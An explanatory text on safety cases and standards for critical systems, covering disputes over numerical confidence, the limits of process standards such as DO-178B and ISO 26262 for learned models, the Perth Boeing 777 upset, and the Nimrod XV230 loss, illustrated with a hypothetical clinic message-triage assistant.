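> weight = [P(*e* given *c*) − P(*e* given not-*c*)] ÷ [P(*e* given *c*) + P(*e* given not-*c*)]

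Suppose an assistant that meets the one-in-fifty target has a 90 per cent chance of doing as well on the test as this one did, and an assistant that falls short has a 10 per cent chance. The weight is then 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. If the developer trained on the test messages, a poor assistant might do as well as a good one. Both probabilities would then be 90 per cent, the weight would be zero, and the test result would be worthless as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually want people to calculate these figures. They think people get most of the benefit from asking the question and answering "high" or "low".

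In one of their examples, an analyst reports that a system "passed N tests". That could also be true of an unreliable system, since almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst therefore instead claims that the system passed N successive tests without a failure and that no other failures were seen.

They also suggest that a second team could write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This team has the easier job, because one strong defeater is enough to make the safety case fail.

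The method leaves a good deal to judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries it on part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. One claim, that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, faced a defeater, and the researchers assumed for the exercise that the remaining doubt was minor. They also found that the method has no fixed threshold for sufficient weight, so whoever applies it has to propose one. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, is sceptical that new notations and tools are what the field needs. He expects more from a better process, in which those building the argument look for ways the system may be unsafe as they build it.

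### The dispute over numerical confidence

A safety case can contain two different numbers. One is part of the claim and describes the clinic, such as "fewer than two missed emergencies a year". The other is the assessor's confidence that the claim is true, such as 80 per cent. Engineers disagree about whether this confidence can be calculated.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for NASA. Most used one of two mathematical tools: Bayesian networks, which compute how probabilities depend on one another, or Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from mere lack of evidence. The inventors had usually offered a worked example with a sensible-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs. For nine of the twelve methods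 they obtained results that no engineer should accept. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed, which overstates the finding. For the other three there was no suitable example to work from.)

In one test they took an argument about 21 hazards, with good evidence for each, and the method gave the safety claim a score of 0.80. They then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the developers had not eliminated it. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed it. When they next described 19 of the hazards with good evidence as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

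Another method accounts for how much the assessor trusts the hazard analysis. With 99.9 per cent trust, it gave 90 per cent confidence that the system was safe. With 0.1 per cent trust, it still gave 86 per cent. Under this method, the doctors at the clinic could consider the hazard workshop worthless and remain almost as confident in the safety case.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts. Nobody had shown that different analysts reach similar scores for the same argument, or that systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such a score to decide whether to put a critical system into service, and they worried that people would trust it too much because it looks precise.

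In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) revisit two simple rules they had proposed earlier for calculating confidence in a top claim. If the sub-claims are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each. If they may be correlated, the assessor adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the clinic's four sub-claims would be 81 per cent sure of the top claim by the first rule and at least 80 per cent sure by the second. The rules work badly for bigger arguments. With 20 sub-claims at 95 per cent, multiplication gives 36 per cent, and the doubts add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no confidence.

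They no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results were too pessimistic and depended almost not at all on the argument's content. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why the author divided the claim. When two sub-claims address the same concern in different ways, for example one through testing a program and the other through analysing its code, confidence can rise from one level to the next. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the method.

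They defend numerical probabilities because people can interpret words differently, but they also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger disaster, managers relied on optimistic risk figures while engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather.

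The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby now calculate confidence only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, and they use it mainly to compare options and find weak spots. Graydon and Holloway mainly objected to letting a number settle whether to release a system. Their demand for evidence still stands, because a method can survive all the known counterexamples and still give different answers to different analysts. For the clinic, a rough figure could help to show that another week of work should go into the trial with the nurses rather than more test messages, but it would be a poor reason to switch the assistant on.

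### Documents that look similar

A risk assessment, one of the inputs to a safety case, identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can use the results to decide which claims they need and what evidence to collect. If the clinic's risk assessment rates a misplaced emergency as "unlikely", for example, the safety case has to give reasons to believe that rating.

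A compliance report lists the requirements of a standard or law and shows how the developer has met each one. It supports the conclusion that the developer complied, but it doesn't establish whether compliance makes this clinic safe.

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, known weaknesses and testing. It may also explain why the developer released the model. But it covers the model for all users, and the developer knows nothing about the clinic's queues or its nurse. The clinic could use the card's test results as evidence if it also argued that they apply to patients' messages.

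A safety case is meant to support a decision on whether to use a system, according to slides by the security company NCC Group (2024). An evaluator reads it along with other documents and gives a verdict, which may be that the system is unsafe.

### From design to retirement

A safety case is most useful when it is started before the system exists. If the clinic's team holds its workshop at the design stage, adding a warning for messages that fail to send takes a few hours. After launch, the same change could require a new version and another round of tests. An early safety case has gaps, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking each one with a claim that reads "something missing here" and has no evidence, so that nobody forgets it.

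The safety case also has to change after launch. Kelly and McDermid write in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that new regulations, new evidence and changes to the design can all challenge it over a system's life. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and updates. The design of such an AI system can therefore change without its owner doing anything.

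A written argument makes it easier to work out what a change affects. Suppose a new manager at the clinic, who never met the original team, wants the nurse to check the lower queues every three hours instead of every hour. She can see in the safety case that one sub-claim depends on the hourly check, that the evidence for that sub-claim came from a trial with hourly checks, and that the limit of two a year depends on it. She can still make the change, but she needs a new trial first.

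Switching the assistant off creates hazards too. Some patients will have saved the old page's address and will keep sending messages there. Before the clinic retires the assistant, somebody has to show that those messages reach a person, or that patients who try to send one see at once that nobody will read it.

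## Does conformity to a standard show that an AI system is safe?

Anyone who takes a certificate as proof of safety relies on an argument, even if nobody has written it down. For the clinic's assistant, the argument would have four premises and a conclusion:

- Sufficient requirements: a developer that meets the standard's requirements has controlled the hazards that matter.
- Fit: the requirements suit this kind of system, a model that learned its task from data.
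- Sound audit: the auditors established that the developer meets the requirements.
- Expected use: the clinic uses the assistant in the way the standard's authors assumed.
- Conclusion: the risk of a missed emergency at this clinic is acceptably low.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but if any is false, an assistant with a genuine certificate can still be dangerous. Most of the evidence about the premises comes from aircraft, cars and security software, where people relied on this argument long before anyone certified an AI company.

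### From a good process to a safe product

Most software standards try to make products safe by requiring a careful process. Hardware wears out, and engineers can estimate from experience how often a part will fail. But software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design, and no practical amount of testing before release can show that such failures are rare enough for an airliner. Committees therefore wrote requirements for how engineers work, which auditors could check.

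Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, argue that this leaves a "large inductive gap" between the process and the reliability that a safety function needs. A good process gives people reason to trust its outputs, such as test reports and design reviews, but much less reason to think those outputs cover the functions that keep people safe. Suppose the clinic's developer used independent testers, who ran every test and traced each one to a written requirement. The doctors can then trust the test report. But if none of the test messages describes a heart attack without mentioning the chest, the doctors still don't know which queue the assistant would choose for such a message.

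John McDermid, quoted by Habli and colleagues, judged in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce better software, although he did not consider the evidence conclusive. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, raises similar doubts. It cites a study of aircraft software certified at the two most demanding levels of DO-178B, which found no discernible difference in the faults that remained, many of them serious and related to safety. The higher level mainly adds a requirement for tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The study is therefore evidence against the value of that kind of testing, but it provides little evidence about DO-178B as a whole, because both groups of software had gone through a demanding process.

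The committee described claims of "extraordinary dependability" for the most critical systems as "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible" when they rest on adherence to a process. It did not reject every safety claim that cites a process, and it considered rigorous processes necessary, for example to show that the software in use is the same software that engineers tested. It also complained that the field had too little data to establish how well any development method works. Jackson's underlying objection in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* is that an argument from good practices depends on whether those practices are effective. He wants developers to produce direct evidence about the software instead.

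The committee also gave an indirect defence of process standards. It thought the excellent record of aircraft software was probably due in large part to the industry's safety culture, with its attention to detail and aversion to risk. Much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the culture that its rules encourage. If so, the standard helps make aircraft safer partly through habits that aren't among its listed objectives. An AI company that adopts a management-system standard might develop similar habits, or it might only produce the required paperwork.

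The gap between conformity and safety is wider for ISO/IEC 42001 than for DO-178B, because ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation that decides how engineers build and check a particular program, whereas DO-178B governs that work directly.

### A fault that nobody tested for

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth on its way to Kuala Lumpur when its instruments indicated that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned safely to Perth.

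The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the event to a unit that measured the aircraft's motion. The unit had six accelerometers and could keep working if one failed. The trouble took four years to develop:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer number 5 failed and began to give false high readings. The software excluded it.
2. The unit restarted whenever someone switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on again. A software error meant that it then no longer recognised number 5 as faulty. The maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the start-up routine did not check it.
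3. In August 2005, number 6 failed. The software excluded number 6 and let the false readings from number 5 back in.

The error had been in the software since its original certification. Other functions had hidden its effects in one version, but a revision released in December 1998 exposed it again. To have an effect, the error also needed an unusual hardware fault, since most failed accelerometers read zero. On four occasions, two accelerometers had failed in other units of the same type without any reported false output.

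Certification depended on tests against the requirements in the initial design, which did not include this sequence of failures, so nobody tested it. The auditors' part of the argument could therefore be true even though the requirements were insufficient. Fortunately, Boeing had kept a function that moderated extreme readings, although analysis during development had indicated that such readings could not occur. The function made the upset less severe.

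Johnson and Holloway argue in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* that if a certified process lets a fault through, other products of the same process may have similar faults. They say this is why the manufacturer went beyond correcting the known fault and reviewed how the software handled many combinations of hardware failures.

They describe the software as compliant with DO-178B. But according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, the software's developers followed the earlier DO-178A, in a way consistent with the changes then going into DO-178B. The upset is therefore evidence about this family of guidelines, but not a clean test of DO-178B.

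The problems went beyond the specification. The Bureau describes both an error in the algorithm and a gap in the testing requirements. Rushby remarked that investigators had traced serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements, never to faulty software, but this case shows that the two can be hard to tell apart.

A safety case might have missed the same sequence. But its author would have had to claim that the team had considered every dangerous combination of failures, and a reviewer could have asked what happens after a restart.

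### Requirements written for ordinary programs

A standard can work well for one technology and badly for another. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can completely specify what each component must do to be safe. They turn the specification into a design and then into code, and check each stage against the one before.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how the standard applies to components that learn their task from data. It considers pedestrian recognition, for which people can give some rules and many examples but no complete specification. A set of training examples can't replace the specification, because it is finite and may not represent what the car will meet on the road. Training doesn't count as a check either, since it adjusts the model to fit those same examples.

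Some of the required techniques also make no sense for a neural network. One forbids programmers from using the same variable name for several purposes, and a trained network has no equivalent. Other techniques still apply, such as testing inputs at the edge of the expected range, or breaking connections in the network to see how internal faults affect it.

In a longer study, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how many of the standard's methods remain usable. They gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it merely recommends it, and calculated:

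> usable share = total weight of the usable methods ÷ total weight of all the methods

The result is an average over the standard's four levels of rigour. "Verification" here means checking a design or program against its requirements, for instance by reading through it, and testing is counted separately.

| What engineers have | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
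| No specification, but a program they can read | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but a program they cannot read | 26% | 97% |

The clinic's developer has neither a complete specification nor a model that is easy to interpret. The table has no row for that combination, but the share of methods that still apply can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 26 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing. These are shares of a 2018 list of methods. They don't measure how much safety remains, because a method that no longer applies may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

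ISO 26262's older definition of a hazard is also too narrow, because it covers only harm from malfunctions. Salay and colleagues point out that a driver may trust automatic steering so much that they stop watching the road, even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned. The clinic has the same problem if the nurse begins to check the lower queues less carefully because the assistant is usually right. A companion standard, still in preparation in 2018, was to cover foreseeable misuse and the limits of a system that works as intended, but Salay and Czarnecki note that it did not set corresponding requirements for software development.

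The 2017 paper recommends several safeguards. Developers can specify part of the task with a rule, such as that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, and use it to filter out mistakes. They can compare two recognisers trained on different data and treat disagreement as a warning. They can also restrict the model to actions already known to be safe. The paper advises against using a single model to turn camera images into steering commands, because engineers can't examine the parts separately and the model's internal structure may change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data.

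The clinic's assistant is a small example of such a single model, since it assigns each message directly to a queue. The developer could add a fixed rule for messages containing "chest pain" and a second model to detect disagreements with the first. Neither would be a full specification, but each would give an auditor something definite to check.

More recent standards work has tended towards separate documents for AI. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety in road vehicles. Other industries rely heavily on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, from which ISO 26262 derives. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ellims, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, reproduces a message by Peter Ladkin, who works in the field. Ladkin wrote that none of the people he knew working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep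 neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. Many of them were instead drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to use "encapsulated" networks in critical systems.

This is one participant's account, from July 2025, of a document still in draft. Encapsulation generally means surrounding a network with other parts that limit the harm its errors can do. Engineers then have to show that the whole system is safe, but not that the network itself meets rules written for ordinary code. At the clinic, these surrounding parts are the fixed rules and the nurse's check.

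Ladkin also thought that ordinary program code written by a language model could not satisfy the existing standards. IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and he did not expect assessors to believe a model-generated claim that they had been met.

If a developer can't meet a standard because it fits the AI system poorly, the developer can't honestly claim conformity, and customers who insist on that standard will buy something else. The greater risk is that the developer meets only the parts that apply and advertises the system as if it met the whole standard. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids the problem of fit because almost any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it, but it does so by setting no requirements for how a model works inside.

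### What an audit can miss

Auditors work from samples, so they can miss a breach, and they can also disagree about what counts as one. The National Research Council reports that, under the DO-178B guidelines, one evaluator might accept a completed checklist where another, drawing on personal experience, would record numerous deficiencies. The guidelines' wording could not settle who was right. In a survey the Council's report cites, 76 per cent of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities.

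The problem is worse in security software. The Common Criteria are an international set of rules that accredited evaluators use to assess the security of computer products. At the time of the study, a vendor typically hired a contractor to write the documents that the evaluators read. The vendor could often exclude troublesome features from the version under evaluation, and evaluators could finish their work without understanding the product deeply.

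Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on a Common Criteria evaluation of Windows 2000, which finished about three years after the product's release. For the successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's engineers analysed likely attacks during development and used tools that search code for errors. Before it had been evaluated, Windows Server 2003 had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities in use. The committee also cites a comparison of databases in which a product with several completed evaluations had more vulnerabilities than one with none.

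These cases show that a buyer could not treat a completed evaluation as a sign of fewer vulnerabilities, although they are not controlled experiments. The second version of Windows was newer, and a committee member had taken part in the work at Microsoft. The evaluators may have done what the scheme required. It directed them mainly to security features such as access controls, but attackers can also exploit flaws elsewhere in the software. The committee compares this focus to judging a building's security by its door locks.

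### When people use the system differently

A product that meets a sound standard and passes a sound audit can still become unsafe if customers use it in an environment its designers did not expect. In the summer of 2005, computer viruses disabled radiotherapy systems in two incidents after the systems' owners had connected them to the internet. The National Research Council gives these as examples of what can happen when software designed for an isolated computer moves to a network.

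People can also start using a system differently without any new equipment. The committee mentions users of hospital systems who looked up doses in a pharmacy database to work out the normal dose, which it considered an invalid use of the information. At the clinic, a receptionist might start to treat the label "routine" as a medical opinion that the patient can wait two weeks. The assistant would sort messages as accurately as before, but the consequences of each error would be worse.

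A device can work as specified and still be dangerous in ordinary use. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite-navigation receiver, saw a low-battery warning and changed the battery. The receiver was designed to reset the coordinates to its own position when it restarted. The soldier then pressed "Fire", and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. An inspector who tested only whether the receiver started up as specified would have passed it. The committee thought that a hazard analysis should have revealed the danger, and that a simple check on the distance to the target could then have prevented the accident.

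This premise is especially hard to support for general-purpose models. A committee can list the conditions in which a boiler will operate, but people elsewhere use the same language model as the clinic to write poems, draft contracts and repair software.

### What standards do well

None of this makes standards useless, and their defenders have good reasons for preferring them to a fresh argument for every product.

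A standard can preserve what people have learned from accidents. After the upset near Perth, the manufacturer tested its corrected software by making several internal parts fail and then switching the power off and on. Johnson and Holloway worry that engineers who don't know about such incidents will repeat the same mistakes. A standards committee can reduce that risk by requiring tests like this one from every manufacturer, including those whose engineers have never read the accident report.

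Lists also make omissions visible. If a standard requires developers to test what happens when a message fails to send, an empty box shows that the clinic's developer has not done it. A free-form safety case has no such box, so if its author never thinks of the problem, a reviewer has to notice the omission unaided.

Standards can also help different inspectors reach the same decision. Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), in *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, argue that regulators cannot cope with hundreds of one-off arguments. If each developer chooses its own kinds of evidence, inspectors have little chance to build expertise by comparing similar products. Even Habli and colleagues, who want arguments about the product, accept that such arguments would require clear guidance and worked examples. They warn that developers may copy the examples instead of thinking, and that companies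 seldom publish successful safety cases because these contain commercially sensitive information.

### The case for precise product standards

Maibaum and colleagues agree with the critics that a good process does not guarantee a good product, and would ignore the process altogether when certifying software. They think the software industry went wrong by writing vague standards about process, whereas older branches of engineering have precise standards about products.

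Critics of software standards contrast them with a Canadian standard for concrete buildings. It requires concrete to have a specified compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, and it prescribes how engineers must calculate the forces on a foundation. Two inspectors who measure the same concrete should get nearly the same answer. The rules are conservative and allow for differences in engineers' ability. They also draw on theory that experiments have confirmed, whereas the critics consider the evidence behind most software standards anecdotal.

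For software, they propose that certifiers describe a product by a set of measurable attributes, measure each one, and use the combined results to decide whether to approve it. They acknowledge that nobody is sure which attributes to choose or how to measure safety, and that there are very few accepted measures of software quality. They think this is why certifiers check the process instead.

Experience with DO-178B partly supports them. According to the National Research Council, extra guidance and special training for certifiers made the assessments more prescriptive and more consistent. But inspectors could all agree on a measurement that has little to do with accidents, as experience with the Common Criteria suggests.

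Opponents of prescriptive rules say that such rules encode past experience and can hold back new designs. Maibaum and colleagues reply that engineers update the rules frequently, and that safety should take priority over creativity when the two conflict. They distinguish normal design, which uses established methods, from radical design, in which some part of the established method is missing, perhaps because the technology is untried. They accuse software engineers of avoiding a culture of normal design, which may be fair for much ordinary software. But the distinction also limits how far their proposal applies to frontier AI. Builders had long experience of concrete before anyone could specify a safe minimum strength, and nobody has comparable experience of how the newest models fail.

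### Which AI properties are ready?

The concrete test works because engineers agree on what strength means and know how it affects the chance of collapse, and because different laboratories can measure it. Some properties of the clinic's assistant meet these conditions much better than others.

| Property | Could two laboratories get the same result? | How much would it tell the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
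| Time taken to sort a message | Yes, on the same equipment | Little, unless the delay is long |
| Obedience to a fixed rule, such as the one for "chest pain" | Yes, for an agreed set of phrases | A good deal about those phrases and little about others |
| Share of emergencies placed in a lower queue | Yes, with the same messages and the same version | A good deal, if its own patients write similar messages |
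| Effect of spelling mistakes on the choice of queue | Yes, once they agree which mistakes to add | Something about hurried or distressed patients |
| Ability to recognise a message it does not understand | Only if they first agree what counts as understanding | A great deal |

A product standard for assistants of this kind could reasonably cover the first four properties today. It would have to specify the test method, the passing score and the number of test messages. The last property matters more than most of the others and is the hardest to define. Many properties that people want from frontier models are also important and hard to define, such as honesty or refusing to help someone who disguises a dangerous request.

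Narrow products are probably the best place to start with product standards for AI. By 2007, smartcard makers had adopted the more demanding levels of evaluation under the Common Criteria, but only seven of more than 400 other evaluated products had reached those levels. A smartcard does a few things in a few ways, so engineers can describe and examine it far more completely than an operating system. By the same reasoning, a model that sorts messages into three queues is a better candidate for a product standard than the general-purpose model it is built on.

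Unlike concrete, an AI model can learn to pass a particular test if its developer trains it on the published test messages, deliberately or by accident. Certifiers would therefore have to keep some messages secret and replace them regularly. Each replacement would make scores harder to compare from year to year, weakening the repeatability that makes product standards attractive.

Even a perfect test would establish only the error rate. The clinic would still have to show that this rate is acceptable, given how often its nurse checks the lower queues.

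### An accident at a certified company

Suppose the clinic's developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the assistant puts a stroke patient's message in the routine queue, where nobody reads it for six hours. Investigators would have to find out which part of the argument failed before concluding, as newspapers might, that the certificate was worthless.

They would first check whether the certificate covered the assistant. If it did, they would look for the risk assessment and test records that the developer's own procedures required. Missing records would mean the auditors had overlooked a breach or the company had become careless after the audit. If the developer had followed every procedure, the case would resemble the upset near Perth, and they would also need to check other products developed under the same management system. If the clinic had stopped the nurse's hourly check,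 the developer's certificate would have had little to do with the accident.

One accident at a certified company disproves the claim that certified companies never have accidents, but it can't show whether certification makes accidents less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 clinics use assistants from certified developers and ten have a serious accident in a year, while 100 clinics use assistants from uncertified developers and five have one. Twice as many of the certified developers' customers would have accidents, but their accident rate would be half as high, at 2.5 per cent against 5 per cent.

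Even that difference would not prove that certification had helped, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it. Researchers could compare the same companies before and after certification, but they would need reliable records of failures. In 2007, the National Research Council's committee found such records hard to obtain for software.

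## How can a safety case go wrong?

Readers have good reason to trust a safety case if it covers the hazards that matter, its evidence reflects how people actually use the system, each step of its argument follows, and competent, independent reviewers have tried to find fault with it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, fell short on all four. An official inquiry later examined how the case was written and checked, so much is known about why it failed.

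### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

A pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through a bay low in the aircraft's fuselage. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the pipe in about 1969, added a branch to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

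Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. It could leave a tank through a valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through joints and seals. If so, perhaps nothing on the aircraft broke. Britain's Military Aviation Authority points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the valve and the pipe both worked as designed. An engineer who looked for hazards only by asking how each part might fail would have missed this one.

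Haddon-Cave considered a leaking fuel coupling the second most likely source. But the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

### What the authors wrote, and what was true

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

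The authors did list a fire started by the hot pipe, as hazard H73. But they overlooked the valve as a source of fuel, although crews had already seen fuel escape from it during refuelling. They also got basic facts about the aircraft wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out:

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area. | The area had neither. |
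| The hot pipe is in use only while the engines start. | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning. |
| Insulation keeps the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections. |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988. By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight. |

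The figure for leaks was badly wrong. If it referred to the whole fleet, 30 leaks in a year would have required 30 million flying hours in that year, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying around the clock. The claim about fire suppression may have done the most harm, because readers who believed it had less reason to worry about a fire.

Correcting these mistakes did not require advanced analysis. A mechanic could have pointed out the leaks, and a pilot could have explained when the pipe was hot. But the people who wrote the safety case did not involve the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, and very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

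In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a duct in the same hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### How three organisations approved it

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished the job properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The company apologised the day after he published the review. Its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures and accepted full responsibility for them.

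The ministry's project team could have caught the problem by reading the reports carefully, but it had left the work to a relatively junior person without enough supervision. When the team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it classified H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports.

On paper, the Nimrod safety case had an author, a customer who checked the work and an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and so they treated the safety case as a way to write down what they thought they already knew.

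Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's leaders, whose repeated reorganisations and target of cutting costs by 20 per cent in five years drew attention away from airworthiness. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he listed the safety case as one of seven factors behind the Nimrod accident. The others included the original design, the age of the aircraft and a history of fuel leaks that people had come to accept as normal.

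Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible because the ministry and its contractors already had most of the relevant facts. The conclusion assumes that once the ministry knew about the danger, it would have grounded or modified the aircraft, even during a period of cuts.

### What the review recommended

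Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but reform them. The regulator and the armed forces would write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He also wanted to rename it a "risk case", to remind its writers to manage risk and not to assume safety. It would have to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

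In one speech, Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security, but he also called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* makes his position sound more hostile than it was by saying that his report counted safety cases among the main causes of the crash.

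In his statement *Nimrod Review* (December 2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name for safety cases did not last in the rules for aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* still requires a "safety case" showing that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its operators are using it safely.

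Some old habits also persisted after the reforms. The Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were too often just a store of evidence, with no argument connecting it to the claim. It commissioned a study of the problem, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the review.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave found that people produced documents stating that equipment was safe at the expense of making it safe, which he called "paper safety". He listed a dozen shortcomings that he considered common in military safety cases, and several of them could easily occur at the clinic. Suppose the doctors pay a consultant who has never visited the clinic to write a 300-page safety case. He gives a spelling mistake on the web page as much space as a misplaced heart attack. He never speaks to the nurse, so he doesn't learn that she often skips the hourly check on Monday mornings,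 when the telephones are busiest. The doctors feel reassured by the document and leave it on a shelf.

Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints about civilian safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A senior railway inspector told him that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness said auditors followed paper trails to check that a company complied with its safety case, but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has found safety cases that made assertions instead of arguments, left major hazards unidentified, or dealt poorly with software and human behaviour. ONR now gives its nuclear inspectors one appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the lessons of Nimrod.

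Inquiries and inspectors mostly report on failures, so these accounts show that paper safety occurs in several industries, but not what proportion of safety cases have this problem.

### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave thought that people had used a good method badly. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies system safety, thinks the problem starts with the task itself. She argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, even if they are honest and competent.

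An author who wants to show that the clinic is safe can report that the nurses found nearly 95 per cent of the hidden messages in its trial, without examining the 11 they missed. Someone looking for ways the clinic might kill a patient would read those 11, and might find that the trial was too easy.

Leveson wants engineers to work like the second person while they can still change the design. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reproduces a slide from one of her talks, in which she tells engineers that using hazard analysis to prove their system is safe is a "futile" goal. In her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she also complains that safety work starts too late and concentrates on compliance.

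The people who wrote and reviewed the Nimrod safety case clearly assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, as her argument would predict. But confirmation bias cannot explain everything that went wrong. QinetiQ's staff had not read the reports, so they could not have interpreted them too favourably.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Others reply that the bias affects every kind of safety assessment. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, states that there is no apparent reason why assessors should be more biased when reviewing documents from a safety case than when reviewing those from a civil aircraft certification.

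This point is reasonable for assessors but weaker for authors. A developer who follows a standard with a fixed list of tests has to report every result, whereas the author of a safety case has more freedom to choose the evidence. But a developer who has passed every test on the list may see no reason to look further, so a standard can also encourage complacency.

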